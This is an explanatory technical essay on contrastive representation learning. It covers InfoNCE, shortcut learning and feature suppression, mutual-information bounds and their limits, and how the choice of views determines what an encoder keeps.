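# Contrastive learning objectives: how they can be gamed and why they need not preserve all the information in the input

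## How contrastive training works and what it means to game it

Contrastive learning trains a neural network without human labels. The network receives an item, such as a crop of a photograph, and a set of candidates, exactly one of which comes from the same photograph. Training adjusts the network until it reliably picks that candidate. The trained network turns images, sentences or sound clips into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together for related items, and engineers use these to build search engines and classifiers. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents models for finding the document pages that answer a query, describes contrastive learning as the main way of training embedding models for retrieval.

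A network can pick the right candidate with much less than a full understanding of the item. If only one candidate is mostly green, average colour is enough to identify it, and a network can do well on thousands of such puzzles while learning little else. Nothing in the matching task guarantees that the network will learn what is in the pictures, although designers hope it will.

### One training step

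The procedure is easiest to follow in SimCLR, an image system that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The training program draws a random batch of N images and makes two versions of each, called views. It makes each view by augmentation, which means changing the input at random. SimCLR crops a region and resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. Two views of the same image form a positive pair.

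Every view then passes through the encoder, the network that turns an input into a vector called the representation. SimCLR's encoder is a ResNet-50, a common image network, and its representation has 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projection head then maps the representation to a shorter vector of 128 numbers, the embedding. The loss depends only on the embedding, but after training, engineers discard the projection head and use the representation for later tasks.

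Next, the program takes one view as the anchor and measures the cosine similarity between its embedding and each candidate's. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The K candidates are the anchor's partner (the positive) and K − 1 views of other items (the negatives). SimCLR uses both views of every other image in the batch as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each anchor 16,382 of them. A softmax turns the K similarities into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the positive's probability. The program averages this loss over all anchors, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the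 average, and draws the next batch.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals gave this loss its usual name, InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In the form that most systems now use, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{s(z,z_j^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here z is the anchor's embedding, z⁺ is the positive's, and z_j⁻ is the j-th negative's. The function s is cosine similarity, the logarithm is natural, and 𝔼 is the average over anchors and their randomly drawn candidate sets. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity. Whiteley (2026) points out in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* that the 2018 version did not include τ; SimCLR and others added it.

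For example, suppose K = 4 and the anchor has cosine 1 with its positive and cosine 0 with each of three negatives. Dividing the fraction through by its numerator gives a loss of ln(1 + 3e^(−1/τ)). A network that guesses gives each candidate a probability of one quarter and has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). At temperature 0.5, the encoder gives the right answer a probability of 71%, and the loss is ln(1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.341. At temperature 0.1, the loss is about 0.0001. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so a loss value is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

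Temperature also determines which negatives have the most influence. The gradient pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its softmax probability. At temperature τ, a negative with cosine similarity 0.5 to the anchor therefore gets e^(0.5/τ) times the push of one with similarity 0, which is about 2.7 times at τ = 0.5 and 148 times at τ = 0.1. A low temperature concentrates training on hard negatives, which the current encoder places close to the anchor.

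Only similarities enter this calculation. Suppose the four photographs are mainly red, green, blue and yellow, and that cropping leaves the overall colour alone. An encoder that sends each colour along its own axis produces a cosine of 1 for the positive and 0 for the rest. It reaches exactly the losses in the example, whether or not it registers anything that the photographs show. (SimCLR distorts colours largely to block this route.)

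### Alignment, uniformity and total collapse

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits into two parts. One is −s(z, z⁺)/τ, which falls as the two views of an item move together. The other is the logarithm of the sum over candidates, which falls as the embeddings of different items move apart. Wang and Isola studied these two tendencies in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), and their names for them have stuck. Alignment means that positive pairs have nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the unit sphere, the surface on which all vectors of length one lie. (Fixing the length matters, because a network could otherwise sharpen the softmax just by making its vectors longer.)

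Their main theorem concerns what happens as the number of negatives, M, grows without limit. Writing f(x) for the embedding of x, they proved that the loss minus log M tends to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where x and y form a positive pair and x⁻ is an independently drawn item. The first term is at its minimum exactly when the two views of an item always share one embedding. The second is at its minimum when the embeddings are perfectly uniform, if an encoder that achieves this exists. With a finite dataset no encoder can have both properties, since perfect alignment leaves one point per item and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. The four-candidate example shows the pull towards uniformity on a small scale. Four embeddings at the corners of a regular tetrahedron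 have a cosine of −1/3 with one another, and the loss at temperature 0.5 drops from 0.341 to 0.189.

If training optimized only alignment, an encoder could align all positive pairs perfectly by mapping every input to the same vector, which would make it useless. This failure is called total collapse. Negatives rule it out because, if every embedding is the same, the anchor also has cosine 1 with the negatives, so all K candidates tie and the loss is ln K, no better than guessing. Wang and Isola deliberately produced total collapse by training on separate alignment and uniformity terms and weighting alignment much more heavily. They also trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a small image dataset, and found that those scoring well on both alignment and uniformity gave the most accurate classifiers.

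Wang and Isola describe uniformity as preserving as much information as possible, which is true only in a limited sense. Evenly spread embeddings distinguish many inputs, but the spread does not determine which property of the photographs the embeddings encode. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) likewise describes the minimisers of InfoNCE by where the embeddings lie, with paired embeddings coinciding and their common direction uniform on the sphere. An encoder could in principle fill the sphere using backgrounds alone, if backgrounds vary enough.

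### Three designs

Van den Oord and colleagues named the loss when they introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a system that works on sequences. An encoder turns each short stretch of the signal into a vector, and a second network summarises the past in a context vector. The task is to pick the true future vector out of a set that also contains vectors from elsewhere. In the speech experiments, each step covers 10 milliseconds, and the network predicts up to 12 steps ahead. It predicts this far ahead because neighbouring instants share a lot of local detail, whereas instants further apart mostly share features that change more slowly, such as the phoneme or the intonation. The designers intended the network to lose some information, namely low-level detail and noise.

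SimCLR created its pairs through augmentation alone, without using sequences. A linear classifier trained on its frozen representations reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph-classification benchmark, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Researchers still compare new methods with SimCLR.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which pairs each image with a caption instead of a second crop. An image encoder and a text encoder are trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the loss averages two cross-entropies, one for picking the right caption for each image and one for picking the right image for each caption. CLIP learns its temperature during training. It uses a single linear map where SimCLR has a projection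 head with a hidden layer, and its only augmentation is random cropping. The team first tried to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. They switched to matching whole captions because they thought it was a potentially easier task. Compared with a simpler model that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order, matching made learning about four times as efficient, as measured by ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training.

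### Measuring what an encoder keeps

To say that a network discards information, we need a measure of information. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures the uncertainty about its value. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.693 nats. An even choice among four candidates has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

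Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal InfoNCE score for a candidate x, given the context c, is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the factor by which the context makes that candidate more probable. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio, so a low loss guarantees some mutual information between the views. The guaranteed amount is never more than the logarithm of the number of candidates.

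Tian, Sun and colleagues used mutual information to define two kinds of encoder in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). An encoder f is sufficient if I(f(v₁);v₂) = I(v₁;v₂), meaning that the encoding of view v₁ keeps all the information v₁ has about the other view v₂. It is minimal sufficient if, among sufficient encoders, it keeps the least information about v₁ itself. The word "sufficient" can mislead, because it refers to information about the other view, not about the whole input. If the views are a photograph and its caption, and the photograph shows a patterned wallpaper that has no bearing on the caption, a sufficient image encoder may keep or drop the pattern, and a minimal sufficient one drops it. Sufficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that the encodings can be used to sort photographs by wallpaper.

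Researchers usually cannot compute these quantities for a real network, so they tend to rely on a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations, and measure how well it predicts some property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool to study networks layer by layer. A poor score may mean that the information is absent or only that a linear classifier cannot read it. On CPC's representations, a linear probe identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for a network trained with labels from the outset. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same representations, so most of the gap came from information that was present but not in a form the linear probe could read.

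### What counts as gaming

"Gaming" here means satisfying the objective through ordinary optimisation without learning what the designers wanted, and it implies no intent by the network. The network usually does this by learning a shortcut, an easily learned feature that lowers the training loss without serving the intended use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collects many such cases, gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Position therefore predicts the label as well as shape does, and the images don't show which feature was intended. The network learns position, so it does well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes move.

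Feature suppression is the failure to represent one useful feature because another already solves the task. Formal definitions vary in strength, which affects how to read the evidence. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson, Sun and colleagues say an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, could recover it. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues set a list of target features and say a representation exhibits suppression if a linear readout has any error on at least one of them. By that definition, a network can suppress a feature that it still encodes completely in a nonlinear form.

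Gaming can happen even when no one has tampered with the training data, which distinguishes it from data poisoning. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) and *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) deal with poisoning, in which adversaries add false image-caption pairs to the data so that a model misclassifies images of their choosing.

Three questions about gaming are easily confused: which solutions the loss permits, which of these training finds, and which features survive in the network. Robinson and colleagues proved, for idealised data and unlimited negatives, that encoders can reach the minimum loss whether they suppress a given feature or distinguish it, so even perfect optimisation does not guarantee that the feature is kept. Which solution training finds depends on the network, the data and the optimiser. In experiments by Chen, Luo and Li for *Intriguing Properties of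 Contrastive Losses* (2020), a few bits of an easy feature were enough to stop a network from learning harder ones. Finally, the loss is applied to the embedding, but users take the representation from before the projection head, which may still contain features that the embedding has lost.

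## How few bits are enough to solve the task

Identifying one item among 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two crops of a photograph usually share much more than 10 bits. An encoder can therefore discard most of what the crops share and still match them almost perfectly. How much it can discard depends on the number of candidates, the temperature and how varied each feature is.

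### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss does guarantee that the embeddings carry some information. To see how much, treat the matching task as a question about position. The program puts the positive in a random slot U of a list X of K candidates and fills the other slots with independently drawn negatives. At the start there are ln K nats of uncertainty about U. Once the anchor's embedding z and the list are known, the remaining uncertainty is H(U|z,X), so together they supply

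$$I(U;z,X)=\ln K-H(U\mid z,X)$$

The softmax assigns a probability to each possible value of U. Its expected cross-entropy is never lower than the uncertainty about U that remains when z and X are known, so the loss ℒ is at least H(U|z,X), and ln K − ℒ is at most I(U;z,X).

The next step connects the slot to the pair. Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, do this by counting in two ways what the list and the slot jointly reveal about the anchor. If we learn the slot first, the list reveals only what the positive z⁺ reveals, because the negatives have nothing to do with z. If we learn the list first, we gain I(z;X), and the slot then adds the rest. The list alone gives no hint of the slot, since without the anchor the positive looks like any other draw, and so the rest is exactly I(U;z,X).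 Equating the two counts gives

$$I(z;z^+)=I(z;X)+I(U;z,X)$$

The term I(z;X) cannot be negative. The encoder also computes each embedding from one view alone, and processing a variable cannot add information about another. Putting the steps together:

$$\ln K-\mathcal{L}\;\le\; I(z;z^+)\;\le\; I(v_1;v_2)$$

Van den Oord and colleagues proposed this bound in 2018, but their derivation relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues gave the first proof without that approximation in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

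The quantity on the left is an estimate of mutual information. Since the loss is never negative, the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 6.93 nats, or 10 bits. SimCLR's 16,383 candidates raise it to 14 bits, and CLIP's 32,768 raise it to 15.

This is a ceiling on the estimate, and the embedding itself can hold more than ln K nats. A high loss does not prove that information is missing, because a higher temperature can raise the loss while the embeddings stay the same. The bound also concerns only the amount of information, so ten bits about a watermark count as much as ten bits about the animal in the picture.

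Even a perfect scoring function leaves a gap, the term I(z;X) above, between the estimate and the mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best attainable value of the estimate is a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how distinguishable the K possible placements of the positive are. For any finite K, this divergence is smaller than the mutual information unless the mutual information is zero. The gap closes as K grows without limit (*Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, 2021), but it can be very large at the values of K that engineers use. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that the bound is loose whenever the true information exceeds ln K, which is likely for natural images.

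The derivation also needs independent negatives, and engineers often break this condition on purpose. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) simulated batches in which all pairs share a random centre, and the estimate exceeded the true mutual information. They also note that CPC learned better from speech when the negatives came from the same speaker as the anchor. If the draws are independent given the speaker, the bound still holds, but for the information that the views share given the speaker, so encoding the speaker's identity does not improve the objective.

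### A code that both views carry

Suppose someone stamps every photograph with a random b-bit code that stays legible in both crops. An encoder could read the code and ignore the photograph. Suppose also that there are K = 1,024 candidates, and that an ideal comparison splits the probability equally among those with the anchor's code and gives the others none. If M of the 1,023 negatives share the code, the positive gets probability 1/(1 + M), and the loss for that anchor is ln(1 + M). Each negative shares the code with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so M is binomial, and the average loss is the expected value of ln(1 + M).

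| Code length (bits) | Information the views share through the code (nats) | Average loss (nats) | Estimate, ln K − loss (nats) | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 3.45 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 6.93 | 0.57 | 6.36 | 63% |
| 15 | 10.40 | 0.0215 | 6.91 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 13.86 | 0.0007 | 6.93 | 99.95% |

Ten bits can give 1,024 items distinct codes, but codes assigned at random sometimes collide, so 10-bit codes still lead to the wrong match more than a third of the time. A few more bits remove nearly all the collisions. At 20 bits the contrastive loss is 0.0007, and since it cannot fall below zero, encoding everything else in the photograph could lower it by at most that amount.

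An uncompressed colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Beitollahi and colleagues use, takes about 1.2 million bits to store, some 60,000 times as much as 20 bits. This ratio overstates how much information two random crops share, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another and the crops overlap only in part. Still, 20 bits would be most of the shared information only if the crops shared very little. Identifying any one of CLIP's 400 million training pairs would take only 29 bits.

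The ideal comparison gives zero probability to candidates with the wrong code, which cosine similarity cannot do. If the positive has cosine 1 and all 1,023 negatives have cosine 0, the loss at temperature 0.1 is ln(1 + 1,023e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.045. A million codes cannot all be at right angles in SimCLR's 128 dimensions, but an encoder could give each code its own random direction, for a loss of about 0.066. An encoder that used every shared detail of the photographs to spread its embeddings just as evenly would lower the loss by less than a thousandth of a nat, because the remaining loss comes from the geometry of the sphere.

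Chen and colleagues, who showed that real networks neglected the image when random bits were added to it, also measured this saturation directly. They made plain images containing only k random bits, repeated at every pixel, and trained a network on just the part of the loss that spreads embeddings apart. The loss stopped improving after a few bits. Each further bit required a batch larger by a constant factor, so 30 bits would need more than a billion images per batch. Judging by the table, this is probably because a code of b bits has 2ᵇ values, and once hardly any two candidates share a code, another bit makes little difference to the loss.

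Accuracy rises with batch size at first, but the gains shrink even as the ln K ceiling keeps rising, which suggests that representation quality does not depend closely on the ceiling. When Beitollahi and colleagues trained with ordinary InfoNCE for 100 epochs (passes through the data), ImageNet linear-probe accuracy rose from 60.4% with batches of 64 to 64.2% with batches of 256. In longer runs by Chen and colleagues, with learning rates adjusted to the batch size, accuracy rose only from 69.3% with batches of 512 to 70.1% with batches of 2,048, although the ceiling rose by two bits. Batch size also affects optimisation, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of candidates.

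### Whether unlimited negatives are a cure

Under the ideal comparison, a code of any fixed length becomes insufficient if enough negatives are added. Once K is much larger than 2ᵇ, about K/2ᵇ candidates share the anchor's code, and the loss is close to ln(K/2ᵇ). With a billion candidates, a 20-bit code that looked perfect with fewer candidates would leave a loss of about 6.9 nats, which an encoder could lower by learning something else about the photographs.

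Cosine similarity weakens this pressure. Wang and Isola's limit theorem implies that, as K grows, the largest possible value of ln K − ℒ approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}-\ln\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{u^\top w/\tau}$$

where u and w are independent random points on the unit sphere. In 128 dimensions this comes to 9.61 nats, or 13.9 bits, at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0.5 it is only 1.98 nats, just under 3 bits. No number of negatives can raise the estimate past this second ceiling, because the similarities of the best and worst candidates differ by at most 2, and the temperature fixes how sharply the softmax can separate them.

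A feature with only a few values can get close to that ceiling. For example, suppose the images come in ten equally common colours, and an encoder maps the colours to ten points spread as far apart as possible on a sphere, so that any two have a cosine of −1/9. With unlimited negatives and a temperature of 0.5, colour alone brings the estimate to 1.62 nats, about four-fifths of the maximum. Encoding everything else in the images could add at most 0.36 nats.

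Robinson and colleagues proved the stronger result that, when features vary continuously, one feature can be enough to reach the minimum exactly. In their model, each item is described by n independent features, each drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. A one-to-one function turns the features into an observed item, so the item determines every feature. Random augmentations then make the two views, and no augmentation makes two different items look the same.

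In the paper's strict sense, an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings carry no information about that feature. It distinguishes the feature if different values always lead to embeddings in non-overlapping regions. Most real encoders would lie between these extremes. The loss is Wang and Isola's limiting loss, the sum of an alignment term and a uniformity term. Proposition 1 is the result mentioned earlier, that for any feature j, an encoder that suppresses j can attain the minimum loss, and so can one that distinguishes j.

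For each feature k, the proof constructs an encoder that outputs only that feature's value. Such an encoder exists because any view is enough to identify the item it came from, and the item determines the feature. Two views of an item share the feature's value, so their embeddings are identical and the alignment term is at its minimum. The feature's values are uniformly distributed on the sphere, so the embeddings are too, and by Wang and Isola's theorem this minimizes the uniformity term. All n single-feature encoders are therefore optimal. The encoder that outputs feature j distinguishes j, while the others suppress it because the features are independent and their outputs contain no information about j.

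The proposition depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of photographs. Colour and background are correlated with the object, so an encoder that recorded only colour would retain some information about shape. The proposition also requires that one feature fill the whole sphere. A class label with ten values cannot do so, and in the limit an encoder that recorded only the label would have a higher loss than one that recorded more (by 0.36 nats in the colour example). The encoder can also be any measurable function, however hard it would be for a network to learn. Other theorems make different assumptions about how positive pairs arise and conclude that contrastive training recovers all the underlying features.

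Robinson and colleagues then looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders, with various settings but no colour distortion, on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that each have one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. When an encoder had a lower InfoNCE loss, a linear classifier using its representations tended to predict colour more accurately, and shape and texture less accurately. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising the digits and worse for recognising the photographed objects.

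These are correlations across settings, which limits what they can establish. The settings included the training temperature and the hardness of the negatives, while the comparison evaluated every loss at temperature 0.5. A setting could thus have affected both the loss and the choice of features without one causing the other. The results do rule out treating a lower loss as a reliable sign that an encoder has kept more of everything. (The same paper proposes a remedy, implicit feature modification, which perturbs the embeddings during training.)

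### Encoders that cannot lose anything

If contrastive training worked by maximising mutual information, it should not improve an encoder that cannot lose information. Tschannen and colleagues tested this with invertible networks, whose input can in principle be reconstructed exactly from the output. They used the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as the two views. Because the networks were invertible, the mutual information between the encoded halves equalled that between the original halves throughout training.

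Training still raised the InfoNCE estimate, along with the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the digit from the encoded top half. On raw pixels, such a classifier reaches about 85%. The true information could not have risen, so something else must have raised the estimate. Training probably rearranged the information into a form that the scoring function could use. That function multiplied the two encodings through a single learned matrix, which is too simple to use information in every form.

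The team also trained an invertible encoder of the same kind to make the digits as hard as possible to classify linearly. A linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels, even though the encoder had kept all the information. Similarly, a PNG file preserves an image perfectly, but a linear classifier would probably struggle with the compressed bits. Keeping all the information is therefore neither enough to make a representation useful nor necessary for a low loss.

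In their next experiment, the network started out very close to the identity function, which preserves its input, but could become non-invertible during training. For each image, the team added the same random vector to the top and bottom halves, so both views shared this noise, and an encoder that maximised mutual information would have had to keep it. The network became steadily harder to invert during training, as measured by its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches a small change in its input. A high ratio means that some changes to the input barely affect the output.

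Tschannen and colleagues infer that the network strongly damped part of the noise. An invertible network has a finite condition number, so this is evidence of damping but does not prove that any information disappeared completely. Damping is consistent with the ln K bound, because with a batch of 128 the estimate could not exceed 4.85 nats, and the 392 shared noise values contained far more information than that.

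In two further experiments, the estimate of mutual information was a poor guide to the quality of the representations. The first varied the scoring function. More flexible functions can give a tighter bound on mutual information, but the representations trained with the most flexible one barely beat raw pixels, while those trained with a simple matrix were clearly better. The second trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to the same value of the estimate. The convolutional encoder gave clearly higher accuracy, although both kinds reached about 94% when trained with labels. These experiments used small digit images, so the size of the effects may not carry over to large photographs, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the idea that equal information means equal usefulness.

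Ryu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repairing the estimate of mutual information. They added a case to the matching task in which no candidate is the positive. The optimal score then equals the true ratio of probabilities, which InfoNCE determines only up to an unknown factor, so one can compute mutual information from it directly. The new estimator followed the true values more closely than competing estimators on test problems with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information. It brought no benefit as a training loss. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 65.74%, compared with 65.98% for ordinary InfoNCE.

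### Limits on measuring mutual information

When an encoder keeps a large amount of the shared information, no method can measure how much with a guarantee that holds for all kinds of data. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered procedures that take N sampled pairs and return a lower bound on mutual information, correct with 99% probability whatever distribution the pairs come from. They proved that, for N of at least 50, any such procedure returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. If CLIP's 400 million pairs were independent samples, this limit would be about 45 nats, or 64 bits.

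The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose no value occurs twice in a sample of N draws. The source might have an unlimited number of values, or it might have a fixed set of several times N² equally likely values, from which N draws would also usually contain no repeats. The second source has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. The sample can't be used to tell which source produced it, so a lower bound that is valid for both must be small. The full proof keeps the common values and replaces only the rare ones with a set of this kind. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be certified.

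The theorem doesn't rule out estimates without such a guarantee, or guarantees that rest on assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. The result can be large, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Poole and colleagues found that when the information is large, existing lower bounds have either high bias, as InfoNCE does because of its ceiling, or high variance, so that repeated estimates differ widely. They constructed a family of bounds that trade bias for variance, with a parameter α that raises the ceiling from ln K to ln(K/α) but also increases the variance.

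### Matching features instead of samples

The ln K ceiling comes from matching samples with samples, and Beitollahi and colleagues studied a second task that avoids it. Write the embeddings of a batch as a table with B rows, one for each image, and D columns, one for each output channel of the network. The two views give two such tables. Ordinary InfoNCE takes a row of the first table and looks for its partner among the B rows of the second, so its estimate cannot exceed ln B. The feature-wise task takes a column, which lists one channel's values for all the images in the batch, and looks for its partner among the D columns. Its loss yields a bound with a penalty:

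$$I_{\text{feat}}\;\ge\;\ln D-\Delta-\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

Here I_feat is the mutual information between matching columns, averaged over the channels. The penalty Δ is needed because the columns, unlike independently drawn images, all come from the same network and the same batch. Its first part is the information that the wrong columns contain about the anchor column beyond what its true partner contains. Its second part is any information in the candidate columns themselves about the partner's position, for instance when some channels have a recognisable pattern of values. Under a Gaussian model, both parts are zero if the wrong columns add no information about the anchor and the channels are uncorrelated with equal variance. The method therefore rescales every channel to the same mean and variance before matching.

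With B = 256 and D = 8,192, the ceilings are 5.55 nats for samples and 9.01 − Δ for features. A network trained with the ordinary loss scored 5.21 on the sample task, so its score could rise only slightly even if it captured much more information. Two standard estimators give values of I_feat between 126 and 224 nats, depending on the training objective, which is many times what the feature-wise bound could certify. A column contains 256 values, so even 224 nats is less than one nat per image and channel. These estimates carry no guarantee, for the reasons McAllester and Stratos gave. The feature-wise score is not a certified bound either, because the team has no upper limit on Δ for its trained networks.

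Training on both tasks at once gave an ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 64.2% for samples alone and 65.8% for features alone. The feature task discourages channels from duplicating one another, and networks trained on both tasks had less correlated channels. But it does not determine what the channels encode, since different bits of a 20-bit watermark would also produce distinct columns that match perfectly.

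## How the choice of pairs limits what is kept

An encoder can ignore much of what two views share and still match them, and information that only one view contains cannot help it match them at all, however many candidates there are. Suppose a collection of photographs shows dogs of four equally common breeds in front of walls of eight equally common colours, with breed and colour independent. Every caption names the breed, and none mentions the wall. Each photograph contains 2 bits about the breed and 3 bits about the wall, but shares only the 2 bits about the breed with its caption. Encoding the wall colour does not help an encoder pick the caption, because all the candidate captions fit any given wall colour equally well.

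The general rule is the earlier one that processing a variable cannot add information about another, known as the data-processing inequality. Let v₁ be the photograph, v₂ the caption, and z₁ and z₂ their encodings. Applying the rule once to each encoder gives

$$I(z_1;z_2)\;\le\; I(z_1;v_2)\;\le\; I(v_1;v_2)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 bits. An encoder that outputs only the breed reaches this limit, and so does one that outputs both the breed and the wall colour.

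InfoNCE restricts the embedding more than this, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors. Suppose each corner of the earlier tetrahedron is the embedding of a caption for a different breed. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.189 at temperature 0.5, only when each image's embedding coincides with its caption's, so the image embedding cannot also encode the wall colour. If the image encoder adds a wall-colour component, equal in length to the breed component and at right angles to all the captions, the cosine with the right caption falls to 0.71 and the loss roughly doubles to 0.375.

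This pressure acts only on the embedding, so the representation can still contain the wall colour in full, as long as the projection head removes it.

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient encodings

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. Using this measure, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split what an encoding keeps into two parts:

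$$I(z_1;v_1)=I(z_1;v_2)+I(z_1;v_1\mid v_2)$$

The first term is information about the other view, and the second is everything else the encoding keeps. An encoding is sufficient if the first term is as large as possible, which is I(v₁;v₂). It is minimal sufficient if the second term is also as small as sufficiency allows. In the dog example, an encoder that outputs only the breed keeps 2 + 0 bits and is minimal sufficient. One that also outputs the wall keeps 2 + 3 bits, so it is sufficient but not minimal.

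Many papers assume that the second term is zero for a minimal sufficient encoding. This holds in the example only because the captions are never wrong. If one caption in ten names a wrong breed, chosen at random, the photograph and the caption share only 1.37 bits. A minimal sufficient encoder must still output the full 2 bits that identify the breed, because each breed makes a different caption most likely. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) discusses a stricter measure of what two variables have in common, which Gács and Körner proposed in 1973. It counts only what someone could work out with certainty from either variable alone. This measure is zero when captions can be wrong in this way, and for most distributions of practical interest. The information that two views share therefore usually has no sharp boundary.

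InfoNCE allows an encoder's representation to be minimal but has no term that enforces this. Federici and colleagues point out that objectives of this family give an encoder no incentive to discard anything, so an encoder that keeps the whole input is also optimal. They therefore added a penalty. Their encoders output a probability distribution over codes, and the penalty grows as the distributions for the two views diverge, which discourages encoding anything that the other view does not predict. *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds a similar term, the squared distance between the two representations.

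Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, argue that trained encoders come close to minimal anyway, because the other view is the only source of supervision. They added each of the two penalties to SimCLR and compared the results with plain SimCLR. Linear-probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all seven datasets, and the team inferred that little unshared information was left to remove. This evidence is indirect, because the team chose each penalty's weight based on accuracy on the training dataset, and a weight too small to remove much would also have left accuracy unchanged.

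### The assumption that tasks need only what is shared

Losing the wall colour does no harm if the later task is to name the breed. Tsai and colleagues state this as an assumption about the data. Writing T for what the task requires, they suppose that

$$I(v_1;T\mid v_2)\le \varepsilon$$

for some small ε, so that one view reveals little about the task that the other does not. They proved that a sufficient encoding then loses at most ε of the input's information about the task, even if it is minimal. In the dog example, ε is 0 for naming the breed and 3 bits for naming the wall colour.

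Tsai and colleagues consider the assumption mild for augmented photographs, because augmentations change an image's style and tasks usually depend on its content. They say it can fail, for instance when the augmentation adds so much noise that it hides the object. Federici and colleagues make the stronger assumption that ε is zero in both directions. Under this assumption, an encoding of one view that is sufficient for the other predicts the label as well as both views together.

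Tian and colleagues proposed the InfoMin principle, under which the two views of an item x should share as little information as possible while each keeps everything x contains about the label y. The best views therefore minimise I(v₁;v₂) subject to I(v₁;y) = I(v₂;y) = I(x;y). If the encoders discard whatever the views do not share, choosing views this way can remove nuisances. The proof assumes that the encoders are minimal and sufficient, which InfoNCE alone does not guarantee.

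The principle predicts that accuracy first rises and then falls as the views share less. Tian and colleagues saw this when they trained on pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between them. Accuracy on two image datasets peaked when the patches were offset by 128 pixels in each direction. Presumably, closer patches shared too much incidental detail, and more distant ones shared too little information about the object.

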